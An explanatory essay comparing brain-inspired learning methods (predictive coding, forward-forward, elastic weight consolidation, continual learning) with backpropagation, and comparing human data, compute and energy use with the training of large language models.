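Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex. In the version Rao and colleagues describe, each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and the lower area sends back the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. These differences quickly revise the brain's estimate of its surroundings and more slowly change its synapses. Rao, who helped devise the theory in 1999, sees growing experimental support for it, but Zador and colleagues call the direct evidence from neurons contested.

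Engineers who use predictive coding to train image classifiers usually run the predictions the other way, from the input towards the output. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, define the network's "energy" as half the sum of its squared prediction errors:

E = ½ Σₖ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

Here hₖ is the activity of layer k, and fₖ computes the prediction for that layer from the activity of the layer before. Training goes as follows:

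1. An ordinary forward pass sets every layer to its predicted activity, so E is 0.
2. The software pulls the output towards the correct answer, which creates an error at the last layer.
3. The hidden layers shift their activity, little by little, until E is as low as it can go. This spreads the error backwards.
4. Each weight changes according to the error in the layer it feeds and the activity of the layer it comes from.

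Consider a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output, in which the input and both weights are 1. The forward pass gives an output of 1. If the correct output is 2 and the software fixes the output there, the energy is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(2 − h)²

and it is lowest at h = 1.5. The error of 1 has split into 0.5 at the hidden unit and 0.5 at the output. The first weight grows by 0.5η and the second, whose input is now 1.5, by 0.75η. Backpropagation would have increased both by η. The two methods agree on the direction but not on the amounts. If the software only nudges the output slightly, and scales up the resulting changes to compensate, predictive coding comes as close to the backpropagation gradient as anyone likes.

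In this scheme, the error affects the activity of the hidden units, which answers one of the objections to backpropagation. The standard version still requires weight transport, because errors from the layers above reach the hidden layers through the forward weights in reverse. The settling in step 3 is also a problem. Bartunov and colleagues thought that any such process would probably be too slow for an animal that has to act in real time.

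### The forward-forward method

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed in 2022 to do without a backward pass. His forward-forward method gives each layer its own small task. The network sees "positive" examples, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 7, and "negative" ones, such as the same picture with the label 3. Each layer adds up the squares of its activities to get a number called goodness, G, and learns to make it high for positive examples and low for negative ones. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for one layer as the average of

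−log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and θ is a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a layer that gives both kinds of example a goodness of 2 can't tell them apart and has a loss of 1.39. If it learns to give 3 to the positive example and 1 to the negative one, the loss falls to 0.63. No error passes between layers, so the method has no weight transport problem and no layer has to wait for another.

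The same independence limits what the network can learn. Wu and colleagues identify two causes. First, all the layers learn at once, so each layer has to keep adapting as changes in the layer before it alter its input. Second, deeper layers represent different inputs more and more similarly, which leaves later layers little information for telling those inputs apart. Backpropagation avoids both problems because it trains every layer toward one common objective. Their proof about the changing inputs applies only while the weights stay fairly close to their starting values, and it sets an upper limit on the remaining error, not a lower one, so it doesn't show that the problem is unavoidable. In their experiments, however, training does improve quickly and then stall.

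### From the failures of 2018 to the largest runs of 2026

Bartunov and colleagues tested whether brain-like learning rules could handle more than toy problems. The team included Hinton and Lillicrap, so it was unlikely to be biased against such rules. They tried feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation, in which learned feedback connections give each layer a target activity. Many of the rules did well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But they did significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and none scaled effectively to large networks on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories.

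The tests also included networks without the shared weights of a convolutional network, since nothing suggests that neurons keep their weights identical. Removing weight sharing made the results worse even for backpropagation. The paper left open whether the learning rules needed to be improved or replaced with better ones, or whether people do well at such tasks because of other features of the brain.

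Later work has overturned much of the finding about ImageNet. A 2019 method called Weight Mirror learns its return weights instead of copying them. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reports that this method trained a standard 50-layer image network to an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. Weight transport is therefore not a major obstacle in practice.

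Predictive coding reached full-size ImageNet in 2026, when Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network whose five best guesses missed the right answer for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Forward-forward methods have also reached full-size ImageNet but remain further behind backpropagation. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) reported classifying 51.58% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while a common network and training recipe using backpropagation gets about 76%. Unlike Hinton's, their method measures goodness separately in different patches of the image, turns the results into a score for each category through fixed random weights, and trains each layer directly on the correct label, without negative examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories and smaller pictures, one configuration in *Covariance-Aware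 Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) matched backpropagation, at 54.48%.

Work on language models came later. In October 2025, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) said it was still unknown whether predictive coding could train a standard transformer. Depth was a large part of the difficulty. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, explain that performance drops beyond about seven layers because the errors stay near the output and the early layers get almost no signal. They joined the ends of a shallow network to make a loop, so that an error has at most four hidden layers to cross. Running the activity around the loop for longer has much the same effect as adding layers. They trained a transformer this way on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia text. It matched a deep equilibrium model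 of the same size, which also runs a few layers in a loop but learns from a gradient that no layer can compute from local information alone. These datasets are the largest language collections yet used with predictive coding, but they are tiny by commercial standards.

In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the biggest language models to use any kind of local learning, transformers with up to 2 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They split each 24-layer network into two or four modules and let no error signal pass between them. Each module learns to predict the next token on its own, but all of them use a copy of the final module's output weights to turn their internal state into words. At 2 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 46.1% with backpropagation, 45.8% with two modules and 45.3% with four.

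That is close, but SOLO is not much like a brain, because backpropagation still runs through six or twelve layers inside each module. The method also needs more computation as the modules shrink, since each needs extra machinery to make its own predictions. The team estimated that splitting the smallest model into eight modules would have added 89% to the computation per token. A strictly local rule sends no error signal back through the network in any form. As of August 2026, Al Mubasher and Awad knew of none that equalled backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-style language model. SOLO, which appeared a month later, is not strictly local.

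### What an engineer would gain

Since backpropagation works, a replacement has to offer something besides biological realism. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists the possible advantages: less information has to move between layers, layers can update in parallel, and hardware that spends most of its energy on communication could use less energy. All of these depend on suitable hardware.

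Forward-forward learning should need less memory than backpropagation because it doesn't have to store every layer's activity for a backward pass, but on ordinary chips this saving can disappear. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) compared a strong version of forward-forward learning with backpropagation on hardware with 8 GB of memory. Backpropagation, which processed each batch of images in small pieces, used 4.18 GB and handled 157 images a second, while the forward-forward method used 7.90 GB and handled 138.

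SOLO does better. With four modules, the 2-billion-parameter model needed 26.7 GB per chip instead of 48.0. It ran more slowly when every chip worked on the whole network, at 46,000 tokens a second against 62,000. But when the team spread the layers over several chips, the spare memory allowed larger batches, and throughput was up to 1.44 times the best they measured for backpropagation with the same division of layers. A gain of that size would matter to a company training a large model, if it held at a hundred times the scale. But the gain comes from splitting the network into a few modules and has little to do with any discovery about synapses.

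Brain-like learning rules have a better chance on unconventional hardware. A fixed random matrix suits optical devices because a disordered material mixes the light passing through it in a fixed, random way. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used this kind of hardware to train a language transformer on film dialogue with direct feedback alignment. Physical circuits could in principle carry out the slow part of an energy-based method simply by settling into a low-energy state. Kerjan and colleagues work on energy-based methods for that reason, but they say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks in particular can run efficiently in hardware. They ran their own experiments on ordinary graphics chips.

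Cheaper training could bring AGI closer by making larger experiments affordable. A new learning rule seems less likely to add an ability that today's models lack, because the better such rules work, the more closely they tend to approximate the backpropagation gradient. Salvatori and Forasassi's looped networks can spend more steps on harder Sudoku puzzles, and one version solved 99.3% of a difficult test set. But this ability comes from the loop, and engineers already have other ways to train looped networks.

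Bartunov and colleagues give the best reason to keep looking. People learn complicated skills that have little to do with anything their ancestors did, so the brain seems to have a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm. Nobody knows what that algorithm is, so it may have properties that nobody has thought to copy. The rules described here are guesses at it, and their record is weak evidence of what the real one could do.

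### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns one task after another tends to lose the earlier ones, whatever rule sets its weights. Psychologists studying memory described this effect in the late 1980s, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting. If developers teach a network to recognise birds and then train it only on aircraft, the new loss doesn't measure how well it recognises birds. Training will change any weight if doing so improves performance on aircraft, including the weights that bird recognition depends on.

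Two weights are enough to show it. Suppose task A works best when both are 1, and depends far more on the first than on the second:

L_A = 5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)²

Task B only requires the two weights to add up to 4:

L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)²

Starting from (1, 1), ordinary training on B increases both weights equally and stops at (2, 2). This solves task B but raises the loss on task A from 0 to 5.05. The weights (1, 3) would have solved B just as well and raised A's loss to only 0.2. Training didn't find that solution because it used no information about A.

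### How the brain keeps old memories

The best-known account of how the brain avoids this is the theory of complementary learning systems, which Hassabis and colleagues credited with inspiring experience replay. In this theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and can store an event after one or a few exposures. Its patterns of activity are sparse and overlap very little, so storing a new memory mostly doesn't disturb the others. The neocortex learns more slowly what many events have in common, helped by the hippocampus replaying them during sleep. Zador and colleagues add that sleep also lets the brain discard information it is unlikely to need.

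Replay helps because the slow learner trains on old and new experiences mixed together. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together leads to weights of about (1.02, 2.80). The loss is then 0.16 on A and 0.016 on B, so the learner retains both tasks.

Developers can do this without a hippocampus by mixing some of the old training data into the new. An animal has to choose and compress what it replays because it can't store a complete recording of its life, whereas an AI company can store nearly everything unless privacy rules or contracts forbid it. The brain's solution would be more useful for a robot with limited storage, or for developers who can't get a model's original training data.

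The brain repeats this pattern on a smaller scale. A reflex keeps your gaze steady by moving your eyes when your head turns, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. New glasses change how far the eyes must move. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, detects the resulting slip of the image and corrects the reflex over hours or days. The correction then moves to a simpler circuit in the brainstem that can apply it quickly, which frees the cerebellum to learn something else. Zador and colleagues take slow learning followed by fast execution as a general design principle.

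### Deciding when to learn

Brains don't learn equally from everything. Neuromodulators, chemicals that certain groups of neurons release over wide areas, help to control when synapses change. Dopamine carries a reward-error signal. Noradrenaline signals arousal and novelty, and shifts an animal between using a strategy it knows and trying others. Acetylcholine affects attention and the timing of changes in the cortex and hippocampus. A simple model of such control multiplies an ordinary local rule by a third factor, m:

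Δw = η · m · (activity before the synapse) · (activity after it)

If m is 0, the synapse doesn't change, no matter how often the two neurons fire together. When something important happens, m rises, and firing together then changes the synapse.

Standard training software adjusts its step size for each weight based on the recent history of that weight's gradients, but it has no separate way to judge whether an experience is worth learning from. Developers make that judgement beforehand when they choose the training data. A model that kept learning in use would need its own way to judge, if only because some users would deliberately feed it falsehoods. The brain solves this problem, which engineers have mostly avoided. But Zador and colleagues also say that neuroscientists are only beginning to understand how these chemicals interact, so there isn't yet a detailed design to copy.

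### Elastic weight consolidation

Some synapses change within seconds, and others only after hours of chemical processes that make a memory last. The idea that a synapse can become harder to change inspired elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and others at DeepMind published in 2017. After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to it. While the network learns task B, a penalty holds the important weights near their old values θ*:

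L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's predictions on task A are to weight i. The software estimates it by averaging the square of a gradient over examples from task A.

In the two-weight example, θ* is (1, 1). Let F₁ = 10, F₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1, so that the total loss is

½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)² + 5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)²

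Its lowest point is at about θ₁ = 1.02 and θ₂ = 2.80. The important weight has hardly changed, and nearly all the change is in the unimportant one. Task A's loss is 0.16 instead of 5.05, and the sum of the weights is 3.82, slightly below the 4 that task B requires.

This matches the result of training on both tasks together, without using any of A's data, but only because the penalty in this example equals A's loss exactly. In a real network, the penalty only approximates A's loss, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from θ*. The penalty also treats each weight separately, although weights work in combination. Each further task adds more protection, until the network has little freedom left to learn anything new. DeepMind's researchers used the method to teach one network a series of Atari games. The network remembered far more than it would have with ordinary training,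 but it did not reach the scores of separate networks trained on one game each.

### Do deployed models need to keep learning?

Zador and colleagues complain that most deployed systems stop learning. They acknowledge the active research on continual learning, but regard the usual substitutes as simulating memory "without implementing learning". Document search gives a model information without changing its weights. Context windows (the text a model can take in at once) have grown from thousands of tokens to millions, but their contents are lost when the session ends. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, does change the weights, but it usually happens offline and can damage older knowledge.

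They also connect this to made-up answers, arguing that without a record of what it has and hasn't experienced, a model has no internal signal that a question is beyond its knowledge. That claim is too strong. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that large language models could often estimate which questions they would answer correctly, though they are far from reliable at it.

The case for the substitutes is stronger than Zador and colleagues allow. For many jobs, the model only needs to get the right information at the right time. An assistant that looks up a customer's history doesn't need that history in its weights, and notes in a file are easier to inspect, correct and delete than a change spread over billions of parameters. A model with fixed weights is also easier to test, because people use the same version that passed the tests.

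A language model's memory roughly resembles the brain's. The context window takes in new facts immediately, as the hippocampus does, and the weights hold slowly learned general knowledge, as the cortex does. Zador and colleagues compare context windows to "fast weights", temporary changes in synapses that store recent events. When a company trains its next model on records of how people used the last one, it moves information from the fast store to the slow one. Zador and colleagues describe a similar process in self-driving cars, which learn from an unusual junction only after the manufacturer has collected the fleet's data and sent out an update.

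The remaining differences are speed and who benefits. The developer decides when to retrain and on what data, and usually produces one model for everybody. Retraining won't readily turn one copy into an expert on a particular factory after a year of working there. Notes and search can help with facts about the factory, but notes may not capture skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a machine sounds wrong.

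Google researchers have tried to fill the gap between a context window and full retraining. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In their test model, Hope, some parts update their weights often as new text comes in and others rarely, so information can pass through several stages of memory instead of two. Google compared this to the range of timescales on which the brain changes, and reported that Hope was better than standard transformers at predicting text and finding facts in long documents. These were research models far smaller than commercial ones, and doing well on a long document is much easier than improving over a year of work.

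In their roadmap, Zador and colleagues call for memory systems with several timescales as a near-term goal, along with shared benchmarks that test more than forgetting. Such benchmarks would help settle the argument. A fair one would compare a model that changes its weights with a fixed model that has good notes, search and periodic retraining, measuring their skill, mistakes and cost over the same months of work.

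## The brain as a yardstick for data, computing power and energy

AI developers can also learn from the brain without knowing how it works, by measuring the data and energy it takes in. People become generally intelligent with far less text and energy than it takes to train a large language model. How much less depends on what one counts, and knowing the ratio, even if it is very large, may not help developers reduce it.

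### Words and tokens

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to the estimate in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At the top of that range a child has heard 84 million by the age of twelve, which researchers tend to round up to 100 million. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so that is roughly 130 million tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion, a figure quoted in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The ratio is

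36 × 10¹² / (1.3 × 10⁸) ≈ 280,000

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the gap close to a million-fold. The gap would be 50,000-fold for a training set of 10 trillion tokens and a million-fold for one of 200 trillion.

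Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants AI to learn "without ingesting half the internet", estimates the human advantage in data efficiency at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports both the estimate and the company's $180 million in funding. The company is selling a solution to the problem it describes, but the simple count gives a figure in the same range.

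The ratio of a model's training text to the words a child encounters doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because the two learn to do different things. The model can discuss tax law in thirty languages, while the child knows what happens when you pull a tablecloth. A fairer test would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and measure what it can do.

### BabyLM: the same words for the machine

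Researchers have run that test every year since 2023 in a competition called BabyLM. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a mixture of transcribed speech to children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may use their own text.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time.

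Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Learning much of English grammar therefore doesn't require trillions of tokens. But the models scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. They also could not reliably pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. Earlier research had found that the circuits for this form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

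Progress from year to year is uneven. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry of 2025 averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while a baseline built on the 2024 winner reached 63.0. The 2026 competition added Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French model, reports that the best score then posted on BLiMP or its Dutch and Chinese counterparts was 80.75%, for English in the 100-million-word track. The French model scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French, but the tests may not be equally hard.

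Even these models get more practice than a child. The 2026 rules, set out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), allow a model to make ten passes over its 100 million words, so it sees a billion in total. The organisers argued in earlier years that people also revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, reply that nobody justified the comparison. They also found that the 2024 winner drew a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. The winner may therefore have picked up some of what the larger model had learned.

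For AGI builders, the most useful result is that imitating childhood did not reliably help. Many entrants presented simple sentences before complicated ones, but this did not consistently improve scores. Bazin and colleagues found that text resembling what children hear had a mixed effect. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. Children provided the target, but the gains came mostly from ordinary engineering changes to the architecture and the training objective. The 2024 winner, for instance, learned both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one.

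### The senses as extra data

A child also sees, hears and touches things. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* tries to count this. One eye's million or so nerve fibres carry about 10 million bits a second. The second eye adds perhaps 20%, because it sees nearly the same scene. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so

1.2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

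A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count the child gets 15 times more data than the model.

Dwarkesh Patel objects that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the sheer amount of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. This is a strong objection to accounts that depend on vision, but a weaker one to accounts that depend on the senses as a whole, since a blind child still hears, moves about and handles objects. It is uncertain how much information the other senses carry, but the essay's guess is that adding them might double the total.

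The number of bits is a poor measure of how much can be learned from data. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before, and an hour of looking at a wall produces a great many bits. A page of a physics textbook contains few bits, but its contents took people centuries to discover. Children's sensory input does weaken the claim that they learn from almost nothing, but it doesn't give us a number to replace 280,000.

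### How much a genome can specify

Perhaps evolution did most of the training, and a newborn starts where a pre-trained model leaves off. The size of the genome limits this idea. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four chemical letters and therefore worth 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can be stored in 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits in total. (Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte for each pair.) Identifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so listing all 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. If the entire genome did nothing but list connections, it could list only about one synapse in 600,000, with no room left for the synapses' strengths or for instructions to build the rest of the body.

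This rules out a stored list of connections, but a genome can hold rules for making them. A rule such as "connect each cell of this type to its hundred nearest neighbours of that type" takes a few bytes and could specify billions of synapses. Weight sharing in convolutional networks works in much the same way. So evolution could have passed on a good deal of useful structure, provided it was regular.

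Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In 2024 he, Sergey Shuvaev and other colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published experiments that imitate it with two networks. A small "genomic" network receives labels for two units of a larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. It has far fewer parameters than the weights it must produce, so it can't memorise them and has to find regularities. The small network sets the large one's initial weights, and the large one then learns a task. The researchers adjust the small network to predict the learned weights, then use it to set the initial weights for the next generation.

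This method could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. A newly wired network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one before training on any examples. On harder image tasks, the compressed wiring also helped the network learn a new set of images. The bottleneck seemed to discard details specific to one dataset and keep what was more generally useful.

The networks were tiny compared with a language model, and engineers must train the large network through many generations, much as evolution had to, before any new network benefits. Still, the idea is specific enough to test at larger scales. Zador and colleagues put replacing random initial weights with such structured starting points on their agenda for five to ten years from now.

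*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a related method that does not draw on genomes. In work from 2026, researchers first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. The model had to infer the hidden rule behind each pattern. It then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, a useful gain but a tiny one compared with the 280,000-fold gap.

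### What people bring to a new task

Rachit Dubey and his colleagues showed in 2018 how much a person's skill at a new task can depend on earlier knowledge. They built a simple video game and then disguised it, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and objects were hard to tell from the background. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program that had no prior knowledge of things like ladders. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge came from their genes and how much they learned in childhood.

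A student driver should therefore be compared with a model that has already had years of general training. The evidence is mixed on how quickly such models learn. A large language model can read the instructions for an unfamiliar programming tool once and then use it correctly. But Dwarkesh Patel notes that developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each professional skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. Models seem to combine things they know quickly but to be slow to learn skills their training didn't cover.

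When people and AI systems get the same small amount of practice, which does better depends on the game. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that builds a model of each game and uses it to plan, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It scored above the human baseline on 15 of 26 games, some by a wide margin. On others, especially those that reward long exploration, it scored far below people. In Private Eye, it got about 100 points, while people get around 70,000. It made up for the limited data by doing a great deal of computing for every second of play.

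### Would a bigger network need less data?

A larger network usually learns more from each token, and the brain has more synapses than any current model is thought to have weights. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, in a paper known as Chinchilla, gives a way to estimate how much size could help. It predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

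L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way, the second term is β/α ≈ 0.82 times the third. Now make the network infinitely large. The second term vanishes, and the third can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss is back where it was. The data needed then falls by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

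Dwarkesh Patel puts the figure at roughly 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. He is right that size alone won't close a gap of thousands for transformers trained in the usual way. But the formula describes training in which a model sees most of its text once, so it can't be used to predict what another method would achieve.

AI companies also have little reason to save data while it is cheap. They often train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the training compute, because a small model costs less to run. Some of the gap in data use between models and children is therefore a business decision. The cost of gathering examples matters more for robots, rare diseases and new kinds of work, where no internet-scale supply exists. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to found Core Automation, wants models that learn continually from 100 times less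 data, according to The Decoder. If he succeeds, models will still train on 2,800 times as many tokens as a child encounters words.

### The brain's computing power

Computer scientists measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one an addition or multiplication. Brains don't work in FLOP, so any figure for them is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same job. The best-known estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

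His main method counts signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse, the extremes are

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software, and he gave less than a 10% chance to a requirement above 10²¹. The number of FLOP per spike is the least certain part of the estimate, because nobody knows how much of the chemistry inside a synapse matters for thinking.

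Thirty years is close to a billion seconds, so the central estimate gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain's development into an experienced adult's. To estimate the same quantity for a language model, multiply its weights by its training tokens and then by 6, since each token costs about 6 FLOP per weight. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, that is

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

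The research institute Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 a year later. The table expresses both runs in thirty-year brain lifetimes.

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP per second) | Thirty years (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 3,800 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 38 lifetimes | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.38 lifetimes | 5 lifetimes |

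Developers some years ago used more computation to train a model than a human brain performs in a lifetime, by Carlsmith's central estimate. Neither of these models could do everything a thirty-year-old can. Either the brain does more computing than Carlsmith's estimate allows, or it gets more out of each operation. Some of the brain's abilities may also come from evolution rather than from computation during a person's lifetime.

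### Yudkowsky's objection

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such numbers in 2020 to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Her biological anchors ranged from the computing a brain does in a single lifetime to all the computing nervous systems have done during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave weight to several possibilities between them, estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, and got a median date of around 2050, which she later brought forward by about ten years.

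In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, called this approach "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount one uses does not usefully constrain how much the other needs. In his view, what AGI requires depends on the algorithms people have at the time, which nobody can infer from biology. He cited Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

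Later measurements of algorithmic progress support part of this. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 180 in five years, so an estimate of the FLOP required means little without a date.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the method as a way to set bounds on a forecast rather than to find the exact year. That is a more modest use, but a range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ is so wide that forecasters must still get nearly everything that matters from other sources.

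### Electricity for one brain and for many users

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses

20 W × 20 × 8,766 hours ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model took around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply about 14,000 brains for those twenty years. The comparison depends heavily on what is counted. A brain can't develop without a body, and the whole body, including the brain, needs about 100 watts, so the same energy would supply about 2,900 people. Neither figure includes the energy used to grow their food or heat their schools.

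Educating a person also trains only one brain, while a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. Spread over 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours comes to 0.5 kilowatt-hours each, about what a brain uses in a day. Running the model takes additional energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to power a brain for 43 seconds, which is less time than most people would need to write the reply. Long tasks, in which a model works through thousands of steps, use far more.

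Estimates of computing power suggest that the model uses more energy than a brain partly because its hardware is less efficient and partly because it does far more arithmetic. Carlsmith's central figure implies that a brain does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, manages about 1.4 × 10¹² at full speed, or 35 times fewer. In practice, such chips run at perhaps 40% of full speed during training, and cooling and other equipment also use power, so a factor of 100 is more realistic. On these assumptions, less efficient hardware accounts for a factor of 100 in the energy ratio of 14,000, and the extra arithmetic accounts for the remaining factor of about 140. A better chip would reduce only the first factor. To reduce the second, developers would need a method that learns from less data or does less work on each example.

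Aviation shows why it is risky to read too much into such ratios. According to AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, a monarch butterfly flies 3,000 to 20,000 times further on a given amount of energy than the best aircraft in the comparison. Airlines still succeed because their aircraft carry much heavier loads and fly faster.

### Spiking and neuromorphic chips

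Neuromorphic chips imitate two ways in which the brain saves energy. The first is to stay idle most of the time. An artificial neuron on such a chip keeps a running total V, which leaks away slowly and grows when signals arrive:

V ← λV + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

Each sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and input that adds 0.4 at every step, V goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires on the third step.

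A spiking chip saves work by skipping inputs that are zero. A standard layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs does a million multiplications every time it runs. If only 2% of the inputs spike, the chip does just 20,000 additions. But a single spike carries little information, so a spiking network may need several steps to convey what a standard network conveys in one. Over ten steps it does 200,000 additions, which reduces its advantage from fifty-fold to five-fold.

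The brain also saves energy by storing memories where it uses them. Most computers keep a model's weights in separate memory chips, and moving a number can take more energy than computing with it. According to figures the engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014, fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took about 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers took about 4. In a survey of brain-inspired computing, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe arrays of memristors as one way to avoid moving the weights. A memristor is a component that stores a weight as its electrical resistance. When a voltage is applied, the current through the memristor represents the product of the voltage and the weight, so the weight doesn't have to be fetched. However, memristors vary from one to the next, which makes the arithmetic imprecise.

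Data centres can reduce the energy used to fetch weights more simply, by fetching each weight once for many people's requests. With 100 requests in a batch, Horowitz's 640 picojoules per fetch become 6.4 per request. A brain can't do this because it serves one body, and neither can a robot or a hearing aid. Neuromorphic hardware therefore has most to offer in small devices that respond to one stream of events.

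Measurements from 2025 fit that expectation. Steven Abreu and his colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, a research chip from Intel. In preliminary tests, it produced text up to three times faster than transformer models on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. The tests compared different models as well as different chips, so the gains can't be attributed to the hardware alone.

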